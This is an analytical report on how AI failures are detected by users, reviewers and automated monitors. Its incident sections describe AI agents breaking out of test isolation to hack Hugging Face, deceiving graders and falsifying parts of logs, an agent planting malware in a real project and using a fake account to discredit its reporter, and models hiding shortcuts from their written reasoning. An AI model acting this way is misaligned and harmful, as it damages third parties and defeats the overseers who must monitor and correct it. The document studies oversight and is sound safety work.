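On 4 March 2026, Anthropic reduced Claude Code's default amount of reasoning because long reasoning could make the program seem frozen. Users soon reported that it felt less intelligent. Anthropic's evaluations had detected a slight drop in intelligence before users did, but the company had decided that faster replies were worth the loss. Users disagreed, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

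On 26 March, a bug began deleting Claude's earlier reasoning. Anthropic had meant to clear it once, when a user came back after an hour away, but the program kept clearing it at every turn. Claude continued to work while losing track of why it had made its earlier choices, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. The change had passed human review, automated review and several kinds of test, and staff use of the product hadn't exposed the bug. An internal experiment made it hard to reproduce, and a separate change to the display hid it in most sessions. Users noticed it first, partly because they were using the public version while staff often had a slightly different one.

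Anthropic later gave the faulty code to two of its models to review. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it could see all the relevant code, and the older Opus 4.6 didn't. The company already knew the code had a bug, so the test doesn't show how often the models would raise false alarms, but it suggests that software could catch a similar bug before release.

Anthropic made the last change on 16 April, adding an instruction to keep replies short. Several weeks of testing had shown no loss of quality. Engineers investigating the complaints then ran a broader set of evaluations, removing one line of the instructions at a time, and one evaluation showed a drop of 3%. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April. An automated evaluation identified this fault, but engineers ran it because of complaints that had begun weeks before the fault existed.

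Users were right about the problems but did not get a quick response. Anthropic began investigating reports in early March but did not at first reproduce the problems in its own use or evaluations. Fortune (2026) reported that some users felt "gaslit" by the company's response and that several said they had cancelled their subscriptions. When the postmortem came out, Willison (2026) noted that two months of complaints had been based on real problems.

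A similar wave of complaints about Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, was harder to explain. Public reports of worse performance increased after the company launched a new model for it on 15 September 2025, although neither staff use nor the main product metrics showed a problem. According to *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025), a team at OpenAI spent a week investigating, with engineers sorting through more than 100 reports a day. They found no single large fault that would explain a steady decline.

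Tibo and the Codex team found several small problems. Some older hardware performed slightly worse. Codex became less accurate when it had to summarise a long conversation repeatedly to save space, and more sessions were doing this. A bug that could make the model switch languages in the middle of a sentence affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Users were also connecting Codex to more outside tools, which may have made their own setups less reliable. Users said that tasks took much longer, but response times had improved overall. In a few of the reported sessions, the team saw the model retrying tasks with longer and longer time limits, so those users may have been right that their own tasks took longer.

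The investigation seems to have missed at least one fault. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, a user called johnzfitch describes tracing a loss of performance to a security change in the version of 1 October 2025. On 8 January 2026, the user sent OpenAI the cause, measurements and a way to reproduce the problem, and says it was fixed the next day. This is the user's own account, but it illustrates how much a good report can speed up a repair. A team had already spent a week investigating complaints from hundreds of people that Codex felt worse, without finding this fault.

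### Child-welfare screeners and a faulty risk score

Chatbot users usually see only the answer. In an older case, people using an algorithm's output could also see the information behind it, and they often made good decisions when the output was wrong.

Screeners at the child abuse and neglect hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which calls to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that used public records to score each family's risk from 1 to 20. If the tool predicted a very high risk that a child would be removed from home, an investigation was mandatory unless a supervisor agreed to drop it. A software fault caused some database queries to return zeros, so the tool sometimes showed the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later calculated the correct scores and compared them with the screeners' decisions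 up to December 2017.

Screeners investigated 66% of the cases that the tool marked as mandatory, but only 57% of those it had marked by mistake. The difference was larger when the score was too low. Among cases shown with a score of 11 to 15, screeners investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and about 30% of the others. When social workers later visited families in this group, their findings supported the screeners' decisions. They opened a case for more than half of the families with underestimated scores, compared with 15% of the others. Screeners were worse at spotting scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale.

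The screeners had taken the tool into account. Of the cases that a correctly working tool would have marked as mandatory, they investigated 58% before its introduction and 71% afterwards.

But the screeners don't appear to have detected the software fault. A risk score is only a forecast, and screeners were supposed to use their own judgement as well, so they could decide that a family was in more danger than its score suggested without concluding that anything was broken. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that screeners might have found the fault if the tool had displayed the data it was using, because they could have seen the false zeros. They add that such a display might instead have made screeners trust the tool and stop checking the original records. Hundreds of sensible corrections to individual cases never led to a report that the software was faulty. For that to happen, someone would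 have had to look at the cases together and ask why the low scores were wrong so often.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think the screeners did well mainly because they could hear the call and look up the correct records themselves. Screeners had also learned the job before the tool existed, and the study can't show whether people trained with the tool from the start would do as well. The screeners' success fits the evidence from air traffic control and pipelines that people do better when they have information the software lacks.

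### Why many users notice a faint fault, and why it takes so long

A fault of tone or quality can be too faint for any one reviewer to detect. If a reviewer reads 100 answers a day and one is normally poor, a fault that spoils another 0.8% of answers would raise that to about two, and the reviewer could need weeks to be confident that anything had changed. A large service has far more users reading its answers, and they ask about far more subjects than any set of test questions covers.

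A fault can also be rare overall but severe for a few people. The routing fault in August 2025 affected 0.8% of requests at first, but Anthropic explains that once a user's request went to the wrong server, their next one was likely to go there too. These users could get one bad answer after another while the average barely changed. Someone who used Claude for the same kind of programming every day would also know how it normally performed.

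The company sees only the complaints, so it can miss a small fault. Suppose a service answers a million requests a day, 1% of the answers are normally poor, and one poor answer in 1,000 leads to a complaint. The company then gets about 10 complaints a day, and a fault that spoils another 0.8% of answers adds 8. If complaints varied only by chance, 18 in a day would soon stand out. But complaints also rise after a new release or a critical news story, and if the normal number moves between 5 and 25, the company can't pick out the extra 8. A fault that spoils 16% of answers adds 160 complaints, which the company would easily notice. Anthropic's experience in August 2025 was similar.

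Complaints can also prompt other complaints. People who have read that a model has got worse may blame the supposed decline for mistakes they would have ignored a month earlier, so a hundred such complaints are weaker evidence than a hundred independent ones. Users may also fail to complain about a fault they enjoy, as the A/B test of GPT-4o suggests. Flattery can be pleasant in a single answer and become irritating or worrying only when it appears throughout a model's answers.

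The table shows how long some of these faults lasted before the company began to reverse them.

| Fault | Began | Days until first reversal or fix |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic update to GPT-4o | 24 April 2025 | 4 |
| Claude requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 30 |
| Foreign characters in Claude's answers | 25 August 2025 | 8 |
| Codex fault traced by a user | 1 October 2025 | 100 |
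| Less reasoning by default in Claude Code | 4 March 2026 | 34 |
| Claude Code's earlier reasoning deleted | 26 March 2026 | 15 |
| Claude Code told to keep replies short | 16 April 2026 | 4 |

These delays include the time it took to notice the fault, convince the company and find the cause. The postmortems rarely give the date of the first correct complaint, so the three usually can't be separated. Users complained soon after Claude Code's reasoning was reduced, and most of the 34-day delay came after those complaints.

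Finding the cause can take longest when the symptom seems trivial. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began to mention goblins, gremlins and similar creatures in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked its answers for verbal habits. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include the word in the check. They found that its use in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch. No evaluation had detected the increase, although a program could easily have counted the word if someone had thought to look for it.

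The number didn't seem alarming at the time. A second analysis led towards the source only after GPT-5.4, when users and staff noticed many more goblins. ChatGPT offered a "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of its responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. While training the model for that personality, OpenAI had unintentionally rewarded it for metaphors with creatures in them, and the habit had spread to answers without the personality. The company retired the personality in March 2026, about four months after the researcher's suggestion. It had already started training GPT-5.5 when it found the root cause, and employees noticed the goblins as soon as they began testing that model in Codex.

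## Automated monitors that read everything AI agents do

Nobody reads most of what an AI agent does, whereas people who use a chatbot read its answers. A coding agent may run hundreds of commands in an afternoon while the person who gave it the task looks only at the finished program. AI companies therefore use language models to read the transcripts. Such a monitor should usually detect a rare failure long before human reviewers do, because the reviewers will probably never open the transcript that contains it. But the monitor can only detect failures in the transcripts it receives, and in two serious agent incidents in July 2026, other security software raised the alarms.

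### What the monitor reads and when it calls a person

The monitor receives written instructions about what to look for and an agent's transcript, which often includes the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes while it works out what to do. If an agent deletes 200 files, the deletion alone doesn't show whether anything is wrong, because the user may have asked for it. The chain of thought may show that the agent deleted the files despite being unsure whether anyone still needed them, which a person looking at the empty folder couldn't know.

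The monitor then grades how serious the behaviour is, which determines whether it alerts a person. OpenAI describes its current rules in its technical report on one of the July incidents, a break-in at Hugging Face. Its monitors look for signs of deception, cheating, data theft and sabotage, among other things, and the company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a finding. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If staff can't conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the agents' work.

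People can disagree about how to grade the same transcript. In one of OpenAI's examples, an automated script asked an agent for the time hundreds of times, and the agent eventually replied with an instruction to delete the user's login keys. OpenAI thought the agent was extremely confused, but some outside readers thought it was trying to make the questions stop.

Agents can do a lot in the thirty minutes between a finding and a notification. On the busiest day of the Hugging Face break-in, the agents took 7,677 actions, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). At that rate, they would take about 160 more actions before the notification. OpenAI's Codex has a mode that avoids this delay for some actions by having a second model review them before they run. The second model can block an action or ask the user.

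### OpenAI's internal coding agents

OpenAI published figures for an earlier version of its monitor in March 2026, in *How we monitor internal coding agents for misalignment*. By then the monitor covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic. Over five months, it read tens of millions of transcripts from coding agents that employees used and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity. Higher-severity cases went to a person for review within 30 minutes. The monitor found agents that were too eager to get around restrictions in order to finish a user's task, but no sabotage or scheming.

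Having people read every transcript would have been impractical. If there were 20 million transcripts and each took five minutes, the work would have occupied about 2,000 people full time for five months. The monitor's 1,000 moderate alerts come to about seven a day, which one person could check. Even if all of those alerts were wrong, the monitor would have falsely flagged only 0.005% of transcripts at that level. Nobody knows how many failures the transcripts contained, so we can't calculate what share of them the monitor caught.

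OpenAI also reported that the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees had reported as a problem, as well as others they hadn't. This is reassuring, but employee reports are a weak test of the monitor. The share of employees' cases that it also caught would be a fair estimate of its hit rate if employees and the monitor noticed failures independently, but they probably don't. An agent deleting the wrong folder is easy for both to notice and a subtle calculation error is hard, so employees will tend to report the easy cases.

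The number of reports matters too. If employees had reported ten interactions and the monitor had flagged all ten, its true hit rate on cases of that kind could still plausibly be as low as 74%, because a monitor with that hit rate would flag all ten about one time in twenty. If it had flagged all of 100 reported interactions, the equivalent figure would be 97%.

The claim also doesn't show whether the employee or the monitor detected the problem first. An employee watching an agent may see it go wrong immediately, 20 minutes before the monitor's alert arrives. Another employee may not find the damage until the next morning, long after the alert. In both cases, the monitor flagged an interaction that an employee also reported.

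The monitor, GPT-5.4 Thinking, was one of OpenAI's most capable models and may often have been checking the work of a very similar model. It might share the agent's blind spots, and a model that was hiding something might not report a copy of itself. OpenAI also runs other monitors on each transcript, including older models, which should help if they have different blind spots.

### Reading a sample and reading everything

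A monitor can be much worse than a person at judging a single transcript and still notice a failure first. Suppose that people read a randomly chosen share r of all transcripts and recognise a share p of the failures they read. They then notice any one occurrence with probability rp. If the failure occurs k times, the probability that they notice it at least once is

P = 1 − (1 − rp)^k

If a person or monitor reads a fraction r of transcripts and recognises a fraction p of the failures in them, a failure must occur roughly 0.69/(rp) times for an even chance of catching it at least once. People who read one transcript in 1,000 and recognise 80% of failures have an rp of 0.0008, so they need about 870 occurrences. A monitor that reads everything needs only two, even if it recognises just 30% of failures.

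Reading one in 1,000 of OpenAI's 20 million transcripts, at five minutes each, would take two full-time reviewers. If a failure occurred ten times a day, the reviewers would have an even chance of noticing it within 87 days. The monitor would probably detect it on the first day.

The formula treats each occurrence as a separate chance to notice the failure. That is reasonable for people who read random samples, but often wrong for a monitor. A monitor that misses one example of a failure because its instructions don't cover that kind, or because the model lacks knowledge of the subject, will probably miss the next example too. The last column of the table shows the extreme case, in which the monitor always catches 30% of the kinds of failure and never catches the others.

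| Occurrences of the failure | People read 0.1% and catch 80% | Monitor reads all and catches 30%, by chance | Monitor reads all and catches only 30% of kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 0.16% | 51% | 30% |
| 10 | 0.8% | 97% | 30% |
| 100 | 8% | nearly 100% | 30% |
| 1,000 | 55% | nearly 100% | 30% |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 30% |

After a failure has occurred about 450 times, people are more likely to have noticed it than a monitor like the one in the last column. Only people can notice the 70% of failure types that this monitor can't recognise. Real monitors presumably fall between the last two columns. A person is therefore most likely to notice a failure first when it is frequent and of a type that the monitor's designers didn't foresee.

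The formula also shows why an agent's users can detect a failure before a company's reviewers do. If users look at every result but recognise only 1% of the failures, they have an even chance of recognising at least one after only 69 occurrences.

Reading everything helps only if the monitor rarely raises false alarms. A monitor that wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of 20 million transcripts would raise 20,000 false alarms, or more than 130 a day. OpenAI's monitor evidently used a much stricter criterion for its moderate alerts. Even if it caught only 30% of failures, a false-alarm rate of 0.005% would give it a d′ of about 3.4, well above the reviewer's 2.2 in the earlier example.

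### When the written reasoning leaves something out

Written reasoning is useful to a monitor because models are often candid in it. OpenAI found that the agents in the Hugging Face incident were highly explicit in their reasoning when they tried to deceive the software that graded their work. But a model may not write down everything that affects its actions, and training can make the reasoning less informative.

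*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The model openly discussed shortcuts 61% less often, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A monitor that relied on the reasoning would have had no evidence of these unmentioned shortcuts. If Google had tracked only how often the model mentioned shortcuts, the model would have appeared to improve greatly.

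Google cites this as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. However, OpenAI has accidentally graded models' reasoning during training and found no clear loss of usefulness for monitoring, although it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. OpenAI still tries to avoid grading reasoning.

The UK's AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, partly because they increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. When the reasoning is uninformative, a monitor has to infer the agent's goal from its actions, and so do human reviewers who read the same transcript. But someone who uses a program the agent wrote can notice that it doesn't work without knowing anything about the agent's reasoning.

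### Who noticed the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills, mainly to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but they found ways to exchange messages on a shared server and reach the internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents that exchanged messages, about 700 of which joined the attack.

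METR, an independent evaluator, examined what the agents did but not OpenAI's own investigation, so most of the evidence on who noticed what comes from the two companies.

| Date in 2026 | Who or what noticed | What they noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | A team at OpenAI | An agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | The leaders of the July response didn't know how significant this was |
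| 27 June | OpenAI's security software | A systematic search of the internal network | On-call staff advised that the test could continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI's monitoring systems | Trouble with the shared server after an outage | Staff rebuilt the server, and tests resumed on 7 July |
| By 13 July | Hugging Face's security software | The break-in | Hugging Face cut off the agents and announced the break-in on 16 July |
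| 19 July | OpenAI's security software | Unusual account activity on the shared server | OpenAI stopped the tests and made the connection to Hugging Face on 20 July |

People at OpenAI noticed the agents' early misbehaviour about two weeks after the first message on the board and a month before the June alert. That month is not a reliable measure of how much earlier people detected the problem, because the agents in May were in training and the June alert came from a later test. OpenAI also says only that the team "observed" the behaviour, so software may have alerted them to it.

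The early detection did little good, even though the June alert came two weeks before the break-in. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the message board. The staff who investigated the June alert found the board and correctly traced the activity to the hacking test, but they didn't think the test had to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes the company's admission that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

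Hugging Face was the first to detect the break-in itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits software that uses a language model to separate real security signals from daily noise. The disclosure doesn't specify when the alert came or whether any employee was already suspicious. According to OpenAI's timeline, the agents first extracted confidential data from Hugging Face's servers at 04:38 UTC on 11 July. Their last recorded action came at 14:14 on 13 July, after the security team had cut off their access. The alert therefore came within about 58 hours of the first data extraction, but how much sooner is unclear.

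Detection could probably have come earlier. noze reports that several of Hugging Face's security tools produced signals during the attack, but the system did not raise their severity as it should have. SANS, an organisation that trains security staff, says each of the agents' probes fell below the threshold for escalation. Most of the attack also took place over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal pages someone within minutes on any day.

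OpenAI took much longer to discover that its own agents were responsible. It found out nine days after the break-in began and four days after Hugging Face announced it. On 17 July OpenAI even contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI does not credit any of its alerts to a monitor that read the agents' transcripts. The company had focused this monitoring on internal coding, and much less on research work such as this test. In the formula above, r was close to 1 for the coding agents and apparently zero for the agents in this test. Their transcripts contained evidence that a monitor could have read. One agent described the attack in its reasoning as "arguably unauthorized", and METR found that agents joined in despite recognising that it was outside their task.

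OpenAI says its current monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but during the investigation the company used hindsight to make its monitoring better at finding these kinds of behaviour. If the current monitor includes those improvements, the incident is not a fair test of it. OpenAI also doesn't give a false-alarm rate with this claim. The page might not have been enough anyway, since the staff who received the June alert let the test continue. OpenAI's new rule, under which staff pause the work unless they can show the alarm is false, might have made more difference than an earlier alarm.

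Even after the incident, people couldn't read everything the agents had written. METR's three investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 very long transcripts, and they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as "often-unreliable". In roughly 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, the agents being investigated had falsified parts of the record, though only on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors read. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues count the investigation of incidents as part of oversight in *Loss of Oversight*, alongside audits before release and monitoring during use. An investigation that depends on transcripts has many of the same gaps as a monitor that reads them.

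Hugging Face had more success with automated reading. Its language models processed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, which the company says would usually take days. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the filters couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out, so the company used a model it could run on its own computers.

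### The UK institute's hacking test

The UK institute (AISI) had a similar failure in one of its own tests between 25 and 28 July. An agent running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring alerted the institute that data was leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began to review the agent's activity within minutes, found the malicious code and stopped the related tests.

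Someone outside the institute had probably noticed the code already. SC Media reports that Sinan Can Demir, 24, warned the project's maintainer that the submission contained malware, and that the agent then used a fake account to try to discredit him. The agent could only have replied while it was still running, so Demir must have noticed the code before AISI stopped the agent. The accounts don't include the time of his warning. He could have written it up to three days before the alert, or in the short interval between the alert and the shutdown.

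Demir noticed malicious code, but he could not have known that it came from a government test, so he had no reason to contact AISI. His warning did not alert the people who could stop the agent. It may still have helped prevent harm, since the developer refused the code, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

AISI's alarm, like OpenAI's, came from software that watched for a side effect of the agent's behaviour. If the agent hadn't sent data through an unusual network, that software might have had nothing to flag. AISI is building real-time monitoring into future tests. It has also scanned about 40,000 old transcripts, containing close to four million messages, for similar behaviour it might have missed.

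Sometimes neither people nor software at the affected organisation notices anything. Anthropic disclosed in late July that its models had accessed three organisations' real systems during hacking exercises, beginning in April. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), Anthropic was able to contact two of the three, and neither had detected the activity before Anthropic told them.

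## Why people miss failures when they only watch

People can miss a failure they would recognise at once if someone pointed it out. They miss more after watching for a long time, when failures are rare, and when the system has usually been right. The earlier transcript calculations assumed that reviewers recognise a fixed 80% of the failures they read, but a real reviewer's hit rate varies with these conditions, even if their skill stays the same.

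### Long watches

During the Second World War, radar operators on British aircraft were missing German submarines, and in 1943 Norman Mackworth began to study why (*Understanding vigilance and its decrement*). He had people watch a clock-like dial and report whenever its pointer made a double step. The test lasted more than two hours, and according to *Revisiting the Concept of Vigilance*, even highly motivated people found it hard to stay attentive that long without making mistakes.

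The fall in detection as a watch goes on is called the vigilance decrement. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews 75 years of research on it. (This is Raymond Klein, not the Gary Klein who studied firefighters.) Mackworth found a clear decline after the first half hour. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, but urging observers to be especially attentive had no effect. The phone call couldn't have taught observers to see the double steps they were watching for, so they must have had the skill all along.

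Psychologists have disagreed since 1963 about what changes in observers during a long watch. Broadbent and Gregory concluded that people adopt a stricter criterion for reporting a signal. In the same year, J. Mackworth and Taylor found a fall in sensitivity (d′). Their observers had to respond about every five seconds, while Broadbent and Gregory's had to respond once a minute or less. Some researchers therefore proposed that the change in criterion matters most in slow tasks and the loss of sensitivity in fast ones. Klein and Feltmate report that others have recently questioned how much the loss of sensitivity contributes.

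People may also stop paying attention some of the time, as Jerison and Pickett suggested in 1963. Such lapses are hard to tell apart from the other explanations. Suppose a reviewer normally has a hit rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, but daydreams through a quarter of the cases and passes them all. The hit rate falls to 52.5% and the false-alarm rate to 3.75%. The standard formulas give a d′ of 1.8 instead of 2.2, and a stricter criterion, although neither changed while the reviewer was paying attention.

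When asked afterwards what they noticed, an overseer with a strict criterion for reporting failures may remember seeing something odd and dismissing it, while one who was daydreaming will have nothing to remember.

### Rare failures

A reviewer who reads stored transcripts has one advantage over Mackworth's observers, because the evidence stays on the screen. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* makes the same distinction between vigilance experiments, in which signals are brief, and breast cancer screening, in which the image remains until the radiologist moves on. But targets in screening are rare, since only three or four in every 1,000 women screened in North America have cancer.

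In 2005 Wolfe and colleagues tested whether rarity alone makes people miss more targets. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Researchers have since found this low-prevalence effect in trained radiologists and airport security officers, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, and drivers are also less likely to notice road hazards when hazards are rare.

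The usual explanation is that people apply a stricter criterion, meaning they need stronger evidence before they report a failure. The table applies the miss rates from Wolfe's experiment to a reviewer who checks 10,000 agent runs, 100 of which are failures. Both rows use the same assumed ability to tell failures from normal runs (a d′ of about 2.95).

| Reviewer's criterion | Failures missed | Normal runs flagged | Total errors |
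|---|---|---|---|
| Suited to a queue in which half the runs are failures | 7 | 693 | 700 |
| Stricter | 30 | 75 | 105 |

The stricter reviewer misses four times as many failures but makes far fewer errors in total. That is a sensible choice if a missed failure is about as bad as a false alarm, but a bad one if it is worse than about 27 false alarms, which is probably true of a data leak. People seem to gradually adopt the stricter criterion without making this comparison.

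*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets became rare, people's criterion became stricter by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect, while d′ showed no reliable change. Professionals' criterion shifted about as much as novices' did. The true average is probably smaller than 1.8, because smaller studies tended to report larger effects, a common sign that studies with weak results went unpublished. The researchers also had usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that qualified.

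The shift was larger in experiments where people learned after every case whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all of this feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. Quick feedback is one of Kahneman and Klein's conditions for expert intuition, so it can help overseers learn to recognize failures, but it can also make them less likely to expect one.

Overseers of AI services often get little feedback. Caruso and colleagues think laboratory studies with constant feedback may overstate the effect in such settings. They also describe experiments in which people sorted items one at a time without feedback. As one category became rarer, people started to put more borderline items into it. A reviewer who rarely sees harmful answers might similarly start to flag mild ones.

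Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, offer a different explanation. They had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls 1,420 times. The T was present in 10% of the displays for one group and 50% for the other. After a quarter of the searches, participants reported whether they had been thinking about the task or something else. They were less accurate when their minds had wandered, and in most of the analyses mind wandering accounted for most of the low-prevalence effect.

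The researchers withheld feedback so that participants wouldn't connect their errors with their daydreams. But Caruso and colleagues found a smaller criterion shift without feedback, so withholding it may have increased the share of the effect due to mind wandering. Both criterion shifts and mind wandering could contribute, in proportions that depend on the task.

### Systems that are usually right

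Automation complacency means checking a system less because it has been reliable. Some of this is reasonable, since checking takes time and 500 correct answers are evidence that the 501st will be correct too. But the overseer can't tell in advance which answer will be wrong.

A related problem is automation bias, in which people accept a system's suggestion instead of looking for evidence themselves. In 2010 Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed complacency and automation bias together and related both to attention. Complacency also overlaps with the low-prevalence effect, since failures are rare in any reliable system. The low-prevalence effect occurs even when no machine is involved, but an overseer who trusts a system has an additional reason not to look.

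In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin measured how far experts defer to an AI agent. They asked 50 specialists in cause-and-effect analysis to study a dataset with the help of a coding agent and recommend a policy. The analysis included four decisions with two defensible options each. Unknown to the specialists, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each decision, and the agent then made the best honest case for it.

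Participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. More than half felt that the final recommendation was more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent.

Both options were defensible, so these specialists didn't miss any failures. Some may have been persuaded by a good argument, and others may have gone along because the choice didn't seem to matter. The experiment can't show whether they would have resisted a bad option. It does show that experts can fail to report how much an agent influenced them, so their word that they checked its work independently is weak evidence that they did.

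### Silent defects in an agent's code

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, October 2026) followed 36 people who knew some Python, step by step, as they checked a coding agent's work. Each person completed six short programming tasks with the agent. It wrote correct code in two tasks, faulty code that failed the automated checks in two, and faulty code that passed them in the other two. When code failed the checks, a comment pointed out the problem. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions, and participants could read the code, test it with their own examples or question the agent.

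In one task, the agent had to add up what gym members owed. The faulty version ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't necessarily reveal this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result. The table shows how far they got with each defect.

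| What happened | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible but different problem | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

Participants therefore noticed about 32 of the defects, or 45%, somewhat more than they fixed. In most of the other tasks, they saw no evidence of the defect because they hadn't run a test that would reveal it. A stricter criterion can't explain those misses, and neither can rarity, since half of the programs that passed the checks were faulty. In ordinary work, where such defects are presumably much rarer, people would have even less reason to look.

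Some participants also handed the checking back to the agent. One copied in the instructions and asked it to handle unusual cases, and another had it write the tests. This can work if the person understands what the tests cover, but an agent that has misunderstood a requirement may write tests that repeat the mistake.

Participants' confidence was a very poor indicator of whether they had missed a defect. In 79% of the tasks with an unfixed defect, participants rated their confidence that the program met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect. Participants saw their results after the first three tasks, but their confidence in the tasks with silent defects barely changed, falling from 4.17 to 4.09.

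People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. Sixteen participants fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed. The ratings were useful only for comparing tasks done by the same person, because people who generally gave high ratings didn't necessarily check more than people who gave low ones.

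Participants also spent longer on the defects they recognised (10.8 minutes) than on those they missed (5.8 minutes). Some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the code, so the difference overstates how much longer they spent looking. They also spent a larger share of the time without typing when they recognised a defect, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Eye movements and heart measurements didn't differ reliably between successes and misses.

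Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents had no clear relationship with success. The groups were small, with only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, and participants rated their own programming skill. But the pattern makes sense if finding a defect depends on knowing what could go wrong in the code, which people may not learn even if they delegate to agents every day.

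Participants fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. They were no more likely to do extra checks in the second round, but their checks revealed the defect more often, and participants were better at recognising it. One participant said that failing a task in the first round suggested there "might be a trap" in the later ones. Practice may also have helped.

The result most relevant to complacency is also the least certain. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a visible failure makes people check more carefully, but that a single success can restore their trust.

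The 11 tasks came from only six people, and the researchers call this evidence suggestive. Participants who met the silent defect before the visible failure in a round fixed it 39% of the time. If the effect of a failure had simply worn off, participants would have fixed the defect in about four of the 11 tasks instead of one. Either a success after a failure makes people more trusting than they were at first, which would be surprising, or some of the difference is due to chance. Overall, participants did about equally well before and after a visible failure.

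The study has other limits. The tasks were short, the researchers planted the defects, and at least one participant put in less effort because the stakes felt low. Success ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks, so a different set of defects could have given a very different average. The paper also doesn't report how often participants suspected correct code.

### Approving one command after another

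Claude Code used to ask permission by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users approved 93% of these requests and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

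A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped checking. If 99% of an agent's commands are safe, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of them. To find out what reviewers miss, someone has to plant commands that they should refuse.

Anthropic ran a test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what, and approving the request did no harm. They refused it 13.6% of the time. Anthropic also gave the same commands to its automated monitor, a classifier that checks each action before it runs.

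| | Monitor blocked the command | Monitor allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused the command | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The monitor blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. The testers caught only six of those it allowed, so they would have added very little as a second check.

Testers also did worse as sessions went on, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue, the rarity of dangerous commands and growing trust would all have this effect, and the experiment can't separate them. But testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even at the start, so long sessions can't be the main reason for these approvals.

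People would probably take more care with their own code than with a project set up for a study. Anthropic published the results to explain why it was making the monitor the default, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly. Anthropic also didn't give false-alarm rates for this comparison. Even allowing for these doubts, a gap of 75 percentage points is too large for the testers to look like good reviewers.

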